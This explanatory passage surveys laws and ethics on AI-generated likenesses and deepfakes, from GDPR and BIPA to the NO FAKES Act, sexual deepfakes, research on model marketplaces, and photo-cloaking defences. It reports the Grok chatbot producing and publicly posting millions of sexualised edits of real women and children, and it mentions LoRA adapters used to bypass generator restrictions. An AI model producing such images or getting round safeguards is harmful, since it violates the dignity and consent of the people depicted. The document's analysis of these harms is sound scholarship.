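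Chinese law is also more generous to the person who gave permission. If a likeness licence has no fixed term, either side can end it with reasonable notice. Even under a fixed term, the person can withdraw for a good reason, though she may have to pay compensation. She can't transfer the right to her likeness or leave it to her heirs, but her spouse, children or parents can sue if someone infringes it after her death.

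England has no general right over a person's likeness. The Court of Appeal said so in 2015, in a case the singer Rihanna won against the clothes shop Topshop for selling a T-shirt with her photograph on it. She relied on passing off, an old rule against misleading customers about who made or endorsed a product. The racing driver Eddie Irvine had used the same rule in 2002 against a radio station that doctored a photograph to show him holding a radio with the station's name on it.

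Passing off depends on the claimant's reputation with customers, which the neighbour doesn't have. The rules on private information would help her little, because the video reveals nothing private about her, and a defamation claim would require serious harm to her reputation. She would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which the UK kept after it left the EU. Equity, the British performers' union, has campaigned for stronger rights against AI copies.

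If Parliament created a personality right, it would have to decide whether people could sell it and how much it would cost to enforce. A right they could sell would suit actors, who need to license their faces. Nobody is offering to buy the juggling neighbour's likeness, so a right that cost little to enforce would be worth more to her than one she could sell.

### Whether a person code is biometric data

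Data protection law is the most natural place to look for a right over the code, because it applies to information as well as pictures. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Dennemeyer, an intellectual property firm, suggests that this may cover a fake video if the replica is clear enough to identify the person shown. The code should qualify too, since it is made to represent one particular woman and the man has probably saved it under her name.

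Even so, the GDPR doesn't apply to the man at home, because it exempts an individual's purely personal or household activity. That would cover making the code, keeping the video and showing it at dinner. But in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about her colleagues on a public web page. So the GDPR would apply to a public post of the video, and to the advert. If the man meant from the beginning to promote his juice bar, making the code could hardly count as a household activity either.

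A company never has this exemption. A business that made codes from strangers' public clips would need a legal basis for doing so, even before it generated any video. The people in the clips could ask what data it held about them and, in many circumstances, demand that it erase their codes. These rights can't be sold, and the GDPR doesn't extend them to the dead, though member states may make their own rules for dead people's data. Exceptions for journalism, art and research also vary by country.

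Article 9 adds a stricter rule for "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". An organisation may not process such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. A person code falls under Article 9 only if it passes two tests.

The first test is the definition of biometric data in Article 4 of the GDPR, which requires that the data result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allow or confirm their unique identification. A code made with a face-recognition network, such as the face tokens in Lynx, very probably meets this definition, because those networks are built to tell people apart. Slot-ID's tokens come from compressed video. They may also meet the definition, though less directly, because someone could use them to generate the person's face and run that face through recognition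 software.

Whether Article 9 applies also depends on the purpose of the processing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in guidelines adopted in 2020 that a shop camera that estimates customers' age and sex to choose adverts falls outside Article 9 if it creates no templates to identify individuals. By contrast, Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet and turned the faces into searchable codes, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview's customers wanted to identify people, whereas the man with the juice bar already knows who his neighbour is and wants to generate her likeness.

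On that reading, most person codes are biometric data in the ordinary sense but fall outside Article 9. The 512 numbers that an office door lock uses to recognise an employee fall under the strict rule, but the same numbers might not if a generator used them only to draw her, as Arc2Face can. She faces the same risk in both cases if someone steals them. A regulator could object that a code for drawing a face can be adapted in an afternoon to recognise it, but the wording of Article 9 refers to purpose, which favours the narrower reading.

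When an avatar company checks who is enrolling by comparing a new recording with the account holder's face, the comparison identifies her and falls under Article 9, even if the code made from the same recording doesn't.

Illinois instead regulates the collection of biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry". Before collecting any of these, a private entity must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep them, and must get a written release. The statute defines "private entity" to include individuals and has no exemption for households. In 2019 the state's highest court held that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. A court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

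If a person code counts as a scan of face geometry, the neighbour could sue in Illinois as soon as the man made it. No other law in the table lets her sue over a code that never leaves his laptop.

It is unclear whether the data these generators derive from a face counts as a scan under the Act. The Act excludes photographs, but several courts have allowed claims over templates that companies extracted from photographs, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In 2024 a federal appeals court decided that numbers computed from a face don't count unless they can identify someone. Lynx's recognition vector would probably meet that standard. The man's lawyer could argue that Slot-ID's tokens record how a face looks and moves without measuring its geometry, and that nobody uses them to identify people. A learned word, as in textual inversion, would be even harder to call a scan,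 because a computer finds it by trial and error.

The Act also forbids private entities to sell or otherwise profit from biometric identifiers, even when the person agrees. A company in Illinois that sold person codes might therefore break the law even if every customer had signed a release. This is a strange outcome for an actress who wants to license her face, so courts may be reluctant to interpret the word "scan" so broadly.

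### Denmark, Cyprus and a right over imitations

In many places, these laws do not cover a harmless fake of an ordinary person if the publisher earns nothing from it. Denmark's government proposed to cover such fakes through the Copyright Act. In 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture, the three governing parties and six others agreed to protect the public against the sharing of realistic digital imitations of personal characteristics, such as a face or voice. Performers would also get protection for their performances.

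According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), the proposal requires the imitated person's consent before anyone makes an imitation available to the public, and the protection lasts until 50 years after the person's death. It therefore covers the neighbour as fully as a film star. It restricts only sharing, so the man could still make the code and keep his video. Showing the video to four friends at dinner probably doesn't count as making it available to the public, but posting it publicly does.

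The draft also extends the right to all natural persons, including foreign nationals, but leaves out Greenland and the Faroe Islands (AEPO-ARTIS, *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations*, 2025, unofficial English translation).

If the neighbour found the video online, she could report it to the platform as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle such reports. That would usually be much quicker than a lawsuit. She could also sue, and a court could order the man to remove or destroy the copies. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains that the Copyright Act's criminal penalties wouldn't apply, so she would have to pursue the matter herself.

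The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and criticism of the powerful or of society. But according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), the exemption doesn't apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A comic video of a minister dancing would be exempt, but a realistic one of the minister announcing a bank closure might not be, even if its maker thought the joke was obvious.

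As of 1 June 2026, the IP Helpdesk still called Denmark's copyright amendment on likenesses a proposal, though news stories sometimes say Denmark has already given everyone copyright in their own face. The planned starting date had moved from 31 March to 1 July 2026, and it is unclear whether parliament passed the amendment in time.

In March 2026 Cyprus's parliament added a right to the copyright statute against imitations of a natural person's physical characteristics or a performer's performance through "deepfake products". Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* describes it as a right of its own kind within copyright. The statute uses the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which covers generated or manipulated content that would falsely appear authentic. That could matter to the neighbour, because if the man put a large caption on his video saying that a computer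 had made it, he could argue that it no longer appeared authentic and so wasn't a deepfake.

### The NO FAKES Act

In the United States, several senators have proposed a similar national right. Their bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), would let every individual, living or dead, authorise or refuse the use of a "digital replica" of their voice or visual likeness. It is not yet law, and the details below come from the version the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in June 2026.

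A digital replica is a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation of a readily identifiable person, in a recording, image or video in which that person didn't appear. The term also covers a real performance whose fundamental character someone has altered. The orange-juggling video is a digital replica, but a cartoon of the neighbour isn't, nor is a video so poor that nobody recognises her.

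The bill makes it unlawful to display, distribute or transmit a replica to the public without permission, even if nothing is sold. The man would therefore be liable for posting the video for fun if he knew that she hadn't authorised it, and he does know, because he never asked her. The bill doesn't define "public". Showing the video to friends at dinner is probably too private to count, but posting it to a group chat with 900 members might count.

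The bill expressly rules out the defence that a disclaimer told viewers the replica was unauthorised or computer-made, so a caption wouldn't protect him. In this respect the bill protects the neighbour's control over her likeness whether or not anybody believes the video, while the Cypriot definition depends on deception.

It doesn't hold a person liable for publishing a generated face that resembles someone else if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person resembled either isn't publicly known or has a likeness with no commercial value. A famous actor could therefore sue over a coincidental resemblance when a private person couldn't.

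#### Licences, children and heirs

The right is property, but its owner can't transfer it while she is alive, and creditors can't take it. In 2006 Fred Goldman, whose son's family had won a large judgment against O. J. Simpson, asked a California court for Simpson's right of publicity as part of the payment, and the judge refused. For digital replicas, the bill would rule out transfers through bankruptcy or court order nationally.

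Under the bill, a living person can license her replica for at most ten years at a time. The licence must be in writing, she must sign it herself, and it must contain "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Sora's old "everyone" setting, which covered whatever other users typed, would be unlikely to meet that last condition if a court treated it as a licence. The bill thus mostly supports the view that a blanket permission isn't enough to cover unforeseen videos. Union contracts that deal with digital replicas are exempt from these conditions, presumably because a union can bargain over the details for its members.

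When a licence ends, the licensee can't make new uses outside its terms, but may go on using replicas already made in a way the licence allowed. The bill gives the person no general power to end a licence early, so an actress who regrets a nine-year deal after one year has to rely on the contract.

Under this bill, a licence for someone under 18 needs a court's approval, lasts at most five years, and ends when the child turns 18 if it hasn't already. If Brooke Shields's mother had licensed replicas of her at age ten under these rules, a judge would have reviewed the licence first, and it would have ended by the time Shields was 15. However, videos made under a licence could remain in use after it ends, so a woman of 30 might still appear in toy advertisements as a nine-year-old.

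When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs, who can sell it. It lasts ten years after the death. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they have used the person's voice or likeness publicly in the previous two years. The committee added that a film or recording still on sale counts as such use. This makes renewal easy for a film star's heirs, but a private person's heirs will probably lose the right after ten years. The law also covers people who died long ago if their heirs register soon after it takes effect and can show recent authorised use. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate could therefore control replicas of him until 2038.

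#### Tools and person codes

The bill treats a general video generator very differently from a file that makes one person. Someone who distributes a tool is liable if any of these is true:

- its primary design is to produce replicas of a "specifically identified" individual without permission;
- it has only limited commercial purpose apart from that;
- its distributor markets it for that.

Other tools would be legal under the bill, even if users make illegal replicas with them. Alibaba could go on offering Wan, and Slot-ID's developers could publish their encoder, because neither is designed around a particular person. An adapter of the neighbour, however, generates only her likeness. If the man put it on a public site without her permission, he would probably be distributing a forbidden product, and she could sue before anyone had made a video with it. He might object that a free file isn't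 a "product", which the bill doesn't define.

The bill doesn't cover an adapter that someone keeps at home. Nor would it stop someone else from running the same three public clips through a lawful encoder to make a code in seconds. The rule on tools would have had the most effect when making an adapter took skill and hours of computing, because people then depended on files that others had shared. It still matters for celebrities, because strangers look for adapters of them, but it does less for a woman whose likeness only one man wants.

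#### Takedown and damages

A platform becomes liable once it receives a proper notice or deliberately avoids receiving one. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes the bill as requiring platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes but not to search for them. The neighbour has to find the video, say where it is, and state in good faith that it is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform must then take it down as soon as is technologically and practically feasible.

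Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also remove later copies that match the video's digital fingerprint, a short identifier computed from the file. This stops people from reposting the same clip. But the man can use his reusable code to generate another video of her juggling lemons, which will have a different fingerprint, so she will have to send another notice.

If she sues, she can claim her losses plus the wrongdoer's profits, or a fixed sum if that is greater:

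| Who broke the rule | Fixed sum for each video |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 |
| An online service that didn't | $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 |

A platform in the last row would reach the limit after 150 displays. The fixed sum matters most for the neighbour, because her actual losses from the advert may be close to nothing. If she won, a court would also order the other side to pay her legal fees, and could add punitive damages if the man acted knowingly. She would have three years to sue from when she discovered the video, or should have discovered it. If she didn't know who had posted it, a court clerk could order the platform to identify the account holder without a judge considering the request.

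The proposed national law would keep in force state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's. It would mostly override newer state laws on replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, except those on elections and on sexually explicit replicas.

### Satire and the free-speech objection

The bill's main opponents expect it to remove lawful speech along with fakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined a letter asking the Judiciary Committee not to advance it. Writing for the EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make it easier to suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech. Trendacosta (2026) writes in *Tell Congress* that it would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms.

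The sponsors reply that the bill already protects such speech. It exempts replicas in genuine news and sports reports, in documentaries and biographical works that don't pass themselves off as real footage, and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". It also exempts fleeting uses, but none of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the sponsors added a procedure for contesting a takedown to protect free speech. They also added an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions.

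The bill protects satire on paper, but in practice that protection depends on how platforms respond to complaints. Suppose the neighbour sits on the town council, and a resident posts a realistic video of her juggling oranges labelled "roads", "schools" and "pensions" and dropping all three. She sends the platform a notice. The platform has no liability under the bill if it removes the video, but it owes at least $25,000 if it leaves the video up and a court later decides that this wasn't "bona fide" satire "consistent with the public interest". A platform earns almost nothing from one clip about a town council, so it will usually remove it.

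The bill reduces the damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica. This video is plainly a replica, so the reduction doesn't cover a platform that was mistaken about whether it was satire.

To contest the removal, the resident must sign a statement by hand in front of a notary, give his name and address, and accept that the council member can sue him. The platform passes his statement on to her. It may restore the video after at least 14 days, but it doesn't have to. If the council votes on its budget the following Tuesday, the joke will come back too late to matter. If the resident wanted to stay anonymous, he will have given that up even if the video is never restored.

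The bill does deter false notices. Someone who knowingly misrepresents a video in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. A council member with a competent lawyer would hesitate. But the resident would have to sue to collect the money, and the council member could say that she had considered the exemptions and honestly thought the video was misleading. The objection therefore seems right about the takedown procedure, but weaker as an argument against the right itself. Congress could address much of it by extending the reduced damages to platforms that reasonably believe an exemption applies, and by letting people contest a removal without a notary.

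That wouldn't satisfy Trendacosta, who also complains that the bill aims at the wrong problem. The property right does suit performers and record companies better than the neighbour. A record company with an exclusive contract could sue over a singer's replica in its own name, while the neighbour would have to do everything herself. Still, the fixed damages and lawyers' fees would give her more than most states do now.

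The senators have the same disagreement. The Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on 18 June 2026 by a unanimous voice vote, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt nevertheless raised First Amendment concerns during the session, and that the Democrat Alex Padilla remarked on the duties the bill places on platforms. In a statement from her office that day, Senator Marsha Blackburn said that AI shouldn't give scammers and predators "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice and likeness.

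On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. Cruz asked whether the bill might apply to the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, or to material from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Blackburn answered that the bill posed no threat to free speech and was a tool against scams that would be illegal offline. Chris Coons, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, called it the most thoroughly prepared AI bill in Congress.

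Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on the text, so the objection may be open to negotiation. The Senate can still debate and pass the bill in the ordinary way, but that takes floor time, and the House would have to pass it too. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

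## Sexual and degrading videos made without consent

The NO FAKES Act would apply only after someone had shown a replica to the public. A man who makes a sexual video of his neighbour and keeps it on his laptop would not violate the Act, though many people would say he has wronged her. Legislators therefore have to decide which act to forbid: making the person code, making the video, keeping it or sharing it.

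### Whether making a private video wrongs anyone

In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the philosopher Benn argues that making the video is itself wrong. Benn starts with ordinary recordings. If two people in a rented flat agree to have sex, an owner who films them with a hidden camera still wrongs them, because agreeing to an act doesn't include agreeing to a recording of it. Making a sexual image therefore requires separate consent.

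Benn then gives two reasons an image might count as an image of a particular person. She may be recognisable in it, or it may derive from a photograph of her, as a blurred picture does even when nobody can tell who it shows. Resemblance alone may not be enough. In an example Benn borrows from Hilary Putnam, an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant hasn't drawn him because it has never seen him. A sexual deepfake normally has both connections to a woman, because its maker starts from photographs of her and wants the result to look like her. So if making a sexual image of someone requires her consent, making a sexual deepfake of her does too.

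Other explanations fit the private video less well. It can't damage the neighbour's reputation while nobody else sees it. It doesn't strictly invade her privacy either, because it reveals nothing true about her body or her sex life.

Benn was writing mainly about software that puts a face onto existing footage. With a person code, the generator draws every frame, and the video need not contain any of the original pixels. Benn accepts that the link to the person could become too weak to matter, for instance if someone used only the colour of one pixel from her photograph. But the purpose of a person code is to carry her appearance from the reference clip into new videos, so the link seems far stronger.

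Benn also doubts that anyone can give open-ended consent to sexual images of themselves. If that is right, a Sora user who let everyone use her character had not agreed to sexual videos, whatever the terms of service allowed. A parent also cannot agree to such videos on a child's behalf, although a parent can agree to a child's surgery.

### The comparison with private fantasy

Most people think a man does nothing wrong by imagining sex with his neighbour, although she hasn't consented to it. Now suppose he makes a video of the same thing that nobody else can ever see, and she never finds out. It is hard to say what the video does to her that the fantasy doesn't, so it seems that either both are wrong or neither is. BC FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn’t require new criminal laws* draws on a similar comparison, describing such fakes as a way for people to explore fantasies they will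 probably never fulfil.

McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, reply that the maker of a deepfake can share the file, on purpose or by accident, and a hacker can steal it. That risk is a good reason for a law, since very few laptops are as secure as the one in the example. But their reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because it makes the wrong depend on a risk that the example rules out.

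Explanations based on harm in general have the same difficulty. Kirkpatrick, another philosopher, notes that existing accounts of deepfakes concentrate on psychological and reputational harm, on damage to people's trust in images and on wider social injustice. A hidden video does little or no harm of the first two kinds. It may contribute to injustice, because men make most such videos and women appear in most of them, but that supports a complaint on behalf of women as a group and doesn't explain what complaint this neighbour could make against this man.

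A better reply is that he has used her, not just thought about her. He took recordings of her face and made them into a video that anybody could watch, with details he didn't have to imagine. A realistic sketch from memory is a harder case, because it resembles her but isn't derived from a photograph. Benn holds that a person's claim grows stronger the more an image resembles her, which would make the sketch less serious than the video but still not innocent.

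Some philosophers are not persuaded, and think the clear wrong is sharing the video. They think a person has a right to influence how others know her, and that a realistic false video interferes with that right only when other people see it. They find making one privately worrying, partly because it may change how the man behaves towards her, but not necessarily wrong in itself.

The disagreement is about whether people have authority over images of themselves regardless of the images' effects. A landlord who secretly films a tenant in the shower wrongs her even if nobody else ever watches the film, which suggests that people do have this authority. But the landlord learns something true about the tenant's body, while a man who generates a video of a woman learns nothing true about hers, so someone who compares the generated video to a fantasy can still reject that conclusion.

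### Why a sexual fake seems worse than a harmless one

Lack of consent can't fully explain why these videos are wrong. *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* (Räsänen, 2026) discusses the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni, who sought €100,000 in damages in 2024 over pornographic deepfakes of her. If the men who posted them had instead posted a fake video of her eating an apple, she wouldn't have consented to that either, but hardly anyone would think it as bad.

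Räsänen argues that people who accept paid online pornography can't easily give the obvious explanation, that sex is special, because they usually defend pornography by saying that sex is ordinary and can be a job like any other. On this argument, they must either question the sale of sexual videos or accept that a sexual fake is no worse than the one with the apple. Räsänen presents this as an inconsistency in people's judgments, not as a defence of deepfakes.

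Sex may be special because it matters greatly who decides about it, not because people must keep it private. A woman who rents out rooms in her house lets strangers in for money, but a burglar still wrongs her seriously. Likewise, a performer who sells her own videos is making a decision that the maker of a fake takes from her. The philosopher Fiona Woollard gives a similar reply, that sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds. Räsänen objects that only the specialness of sex could explain why. That may be true, but if sex is special in this way, it doesn't count against the performer.

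The same reasoning applies to some degrading videos that aren't sexual. A person may object as strongly to a fake video of her begging for her life or mocking her dead father as to one of her naked.

### Making the code, keeping the file and sharing it

Benn's argument doesn't show that making a person code is wrong in itself, because a code isn't an image. The same file could be used to make a video of the neighbour tying her shoelaces or a sexual one. Whether making the code is objectionable depends on what the maker intends, or what he knows others will do with it. If he posts an adapter of her where people trade sexual material, he gives strangers the means to wrong her and can't supervise them.

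Even when a video was made innocently, keeping it raises a separate issue. A couple might agree to make a sexual video of themselves with their avatars. If they separate and she asks him to delete it, her earlier consent means he did nothing wrong at the time, but it doesn't justify his continuing to watch it. Someone who receives a fake he never asked for is in a similar position once he realises what it is.

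Sharing such a video is usually much worse than making it, even if making it is already wrong. The woman's colleagues may see it, strangers may harass her, and she may never know how many copies exist. A caption saying that the video is fake keeps viewers from believing it is real, but it doesn't protect her from humiliation.

### The trade in models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models that produce pictures of real people. They began with Civitai, a site where users share and tag modified image generators. On inspection, they found that almost all models tagged "Celebrity" produced photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so they collected the records of every model with that tag. By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, four-fifths of them LoRA adapters, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November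 2022.

The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two open generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models of every kind. They left out models with few downloads and labelled the rest by hand. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 showed a woman and one showed a man.

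The term "celebrity" was applied loosely, even to someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and plenty of private people have that many online.

These numbers measure the supply of models, not how much abuse resulted. One download may lead to no pictures or to thousands, and the models made still images, not video. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to leave those tags off. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that the rule governed the example pictures on the site, so a model capable of making sexual images could stay up if its examples were not suggestive.

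A few accounts uploaded many of the models. One uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 accounts uploaded just one. Tips totaled roughly $1,500, so they can't have been much of a motive. Users could also post a bounty, a reward for content they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most bounties were for LoRA adapters, so the people posting them wanted something they could reuse, not just a finished picture.

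### After Civitai's ban

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many of the models soon reappeared elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter traced them by entering researchers' data into an archive of Civitai's pages. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but a model isn't sexual content itself, and its user might never make any. Hawkins and colleagues think all such models fall under another of the site's rules, which prohibits publishing content without the consent of the people represented.

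Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, searched an anonymous message board for effects of the ban. Using software to label 282,154 posts from June to November 2025, they found that mentions of adapters and other resources rose briefly in July and August. They suggest that some of the trade may have moved there from Civitai. The evidence is thin because they began collecting posts on 9 June, after the ban, and had no earlier months for comparison. The missing days in June would also make July look busier even if nothing had changed.

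People still depended a lot on others' skill. Of 17,702 requests for someone to generate an image, 62 got one in reply. Among the regular named users who posted generated images, 71 had started in other roles, and 40 of those had been in contact with someone who shared tools or instructions before posting images themselves. Removing the guides and the ready-made adapters could therefore stop some people, although others would turn to commercial apps.

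*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual models shared in a similar community, including 864 adapters of specific people. Nearly all came through one public archive. Of the models there, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. This shows that deletion often fails, but not that 63% of all deleted models survive, because the archive is for removed models. The study recommends that hosts focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

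Neither study shows whether people made fewer sexual images after the ban. Both also cover famous women better than private people. Medeiros and colleagues found private targets in fewer than 1% of posts, but they also cite reports since 2023 of pupils making sexual images of classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries. At least 600 victims are known. A pupil can make these images with a commercial app, without visiting a forum or obtaining an adapter.

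### Grok and the single photograph

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that people can address in public posts on his social network, X. From late December 2025, users asked it to edit real photos of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok edited the photos and posted the results publicly in one step, often under the woman's own post. Each edit needed only a single photo for the likeness, so nobody had to train or store a person code.

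Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The figure is based on separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes a broader estimate by the campaign group that included men and children. The group used AI to help examine 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. It estimated that around 23,000 appeared to show children. These counts depend on the classifier's criteria, and it isn't always possible to tell from a finished image whether it was made from a photo of a real person. Even if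 only half were, that would be about 1.5 million images.

In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission both opened investigations that month.

### Which acts the laws forbid

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, or to threaten to do so. The ban covers any "digital forgery" that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real image. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or caused it. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

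Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The victim doesn't have to sue, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. But, as under the NO FAKES Act, she has to find and report each new video herself. The duty took effect too late to help the women whose photos Grok altered in January. Many of them would have struggled to use it anyway, since the Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual acts but not ordinary bikini pictures.

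England and Wales go further and ban making these images even in private. Sharing intimate deepfakes without consent has been a specific offence there since January 2024. In February 2025, a New Statesman article (2025) argued that the woman's lack of consent should be enough to make creating one a crime too. A law passed that June took this approach. Since February 2026, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or ask someone else to, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The maker's motive doesn't matter. The man with the laptop has therefore committed a crime, though the police are unlikely to learn of it unless the video is shared or leaked.

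The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is aimed at the people who supply and use the tools. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the text. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without her explicit consent. A supplier breaks the rule if either of these is true:

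- producing such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

The second condition can apply to a general-purpose generator, and it would fit a case like Grok's if the pictures were explicit enough. Openly released systems aren't exempt. A user breaks the rule only if he uses a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act generally doesn't cover purely personal use, so the ban probably doesn't apply to a man making this material at home.

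It is harder to tell whether the ban covers an adapter, because the wording refers to AI systems and an adapter does nothing until someone adds it to a generator. The ban clearly covers a website that combines the two and sells the results. Someone who only posts the file could argue that he supplied a component, and the company behind the generator could argue that adding an adapter is a significant modification. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines in December, with a deadline of 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

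Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. A small nudification company with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU. One day into the ban is too early to judge enforcement, but operators outside Europe may ignore it.

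The table shows how these laws treat sexual videos of adults. Making or keeping sexual images of children falls under separate, stricter laws on child sexual abuse material.

| Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban | Offences in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a person code | no | no | no |
| Making a sexual video at home | no | probably not | yes |
| Keeping it | no | no | no |
| Publishing it | yes | not in itself | yes |
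| Supplying a general generator without safeguards | no | yes, if misuse is foreseeable | no |
| Sharing an adapter of a real person | no | unclear | possibly, as assisting a crime |

Medeiros and colleagues criticise American law for covering only the people who post images and the platforms that host them, and not those who supply the tools and teach others. The UK government said in January 2026 that it would also outlaw supplying nudification tools, through a bill then before Parliament.

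None of these laws covers most degrading videos that aren't sexual, though English law does count pictures of someone using the toilet as intimate. If a neighbour made a fake video of a woman confessing to hurting her child, she would have to rely on defamation law or on the general rights over her likeness.

### What hosts and developers can prevent

A host can refuse an adapter before anyone downloads it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites require evidence of consent from the person depicted and ban persistent uploaders. They also found that Civitai enforced some rules well. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and the researchers came across no models for photorealistic pictures of children. Checking an adapter by running it could mean creating illegal images, so *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examines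 how to recognise abusive adapters from the numbers in the file. Uploaders can still move to a less careful host, but they lose Civitai's large audience.

In a closed product, where the generator stays on the company's computers, the company can check both the request and the finished video. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions abuse detection and safe prompt design among the safeguards the EU now expects. X's change to Grok shows that a company can restrict every user at once, but may wait until millions of images are public before doing so. Outside pressure can help. Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a letter reported by NBC News.

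The developer of a downloadable generator has one good opportunity to limit abuse: before release, it can leave sexual pictures out of the training data so that the generator draws them badly. But *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* describes LoRA adapters as a way to get around a generator's restrictions through fine-tuning, and the developer can't recall copies that people already have. Leaving the pictures out still makes abuse less convenient, particularly for someone who doesn't know how to fine-tune a generator.

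### Altering photographs to spoil training

People can also try to protect their own pictures. In 2023 researchers published Anti-DreamBooth, which makes changes to a photo that are hard to see but disrupt training on it. If x is the photo and δ the change, the program looks for

δ\* = arg max over δ of L(θ(δ), x + δ), with |δ| ≤ η

Here θ(δ) stands for the weights of a generator trained on the altered photos, and L is its error when it tries to remove noise from them. The limit η keeps the change small. The program trains a trial generator on the photos, then adjusts the photos to make that generator fail. In the researchers' tests, DreamBooth models trained on protected photos produced badly distorted faces.

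The protection is fragile because the person has to choose δ before knowing which generator or method someone will use against her. She can't improve the protection on a photo she has already posted, while an attacker can wait for better tools. In 2025 Hönig and colleagues published tests of similar protections for artists' pictures and found that simple, widely available techniques could defeat all the ones they tried. Those protections are meant for artists' styles rather than faces, but they rest on the same principle.

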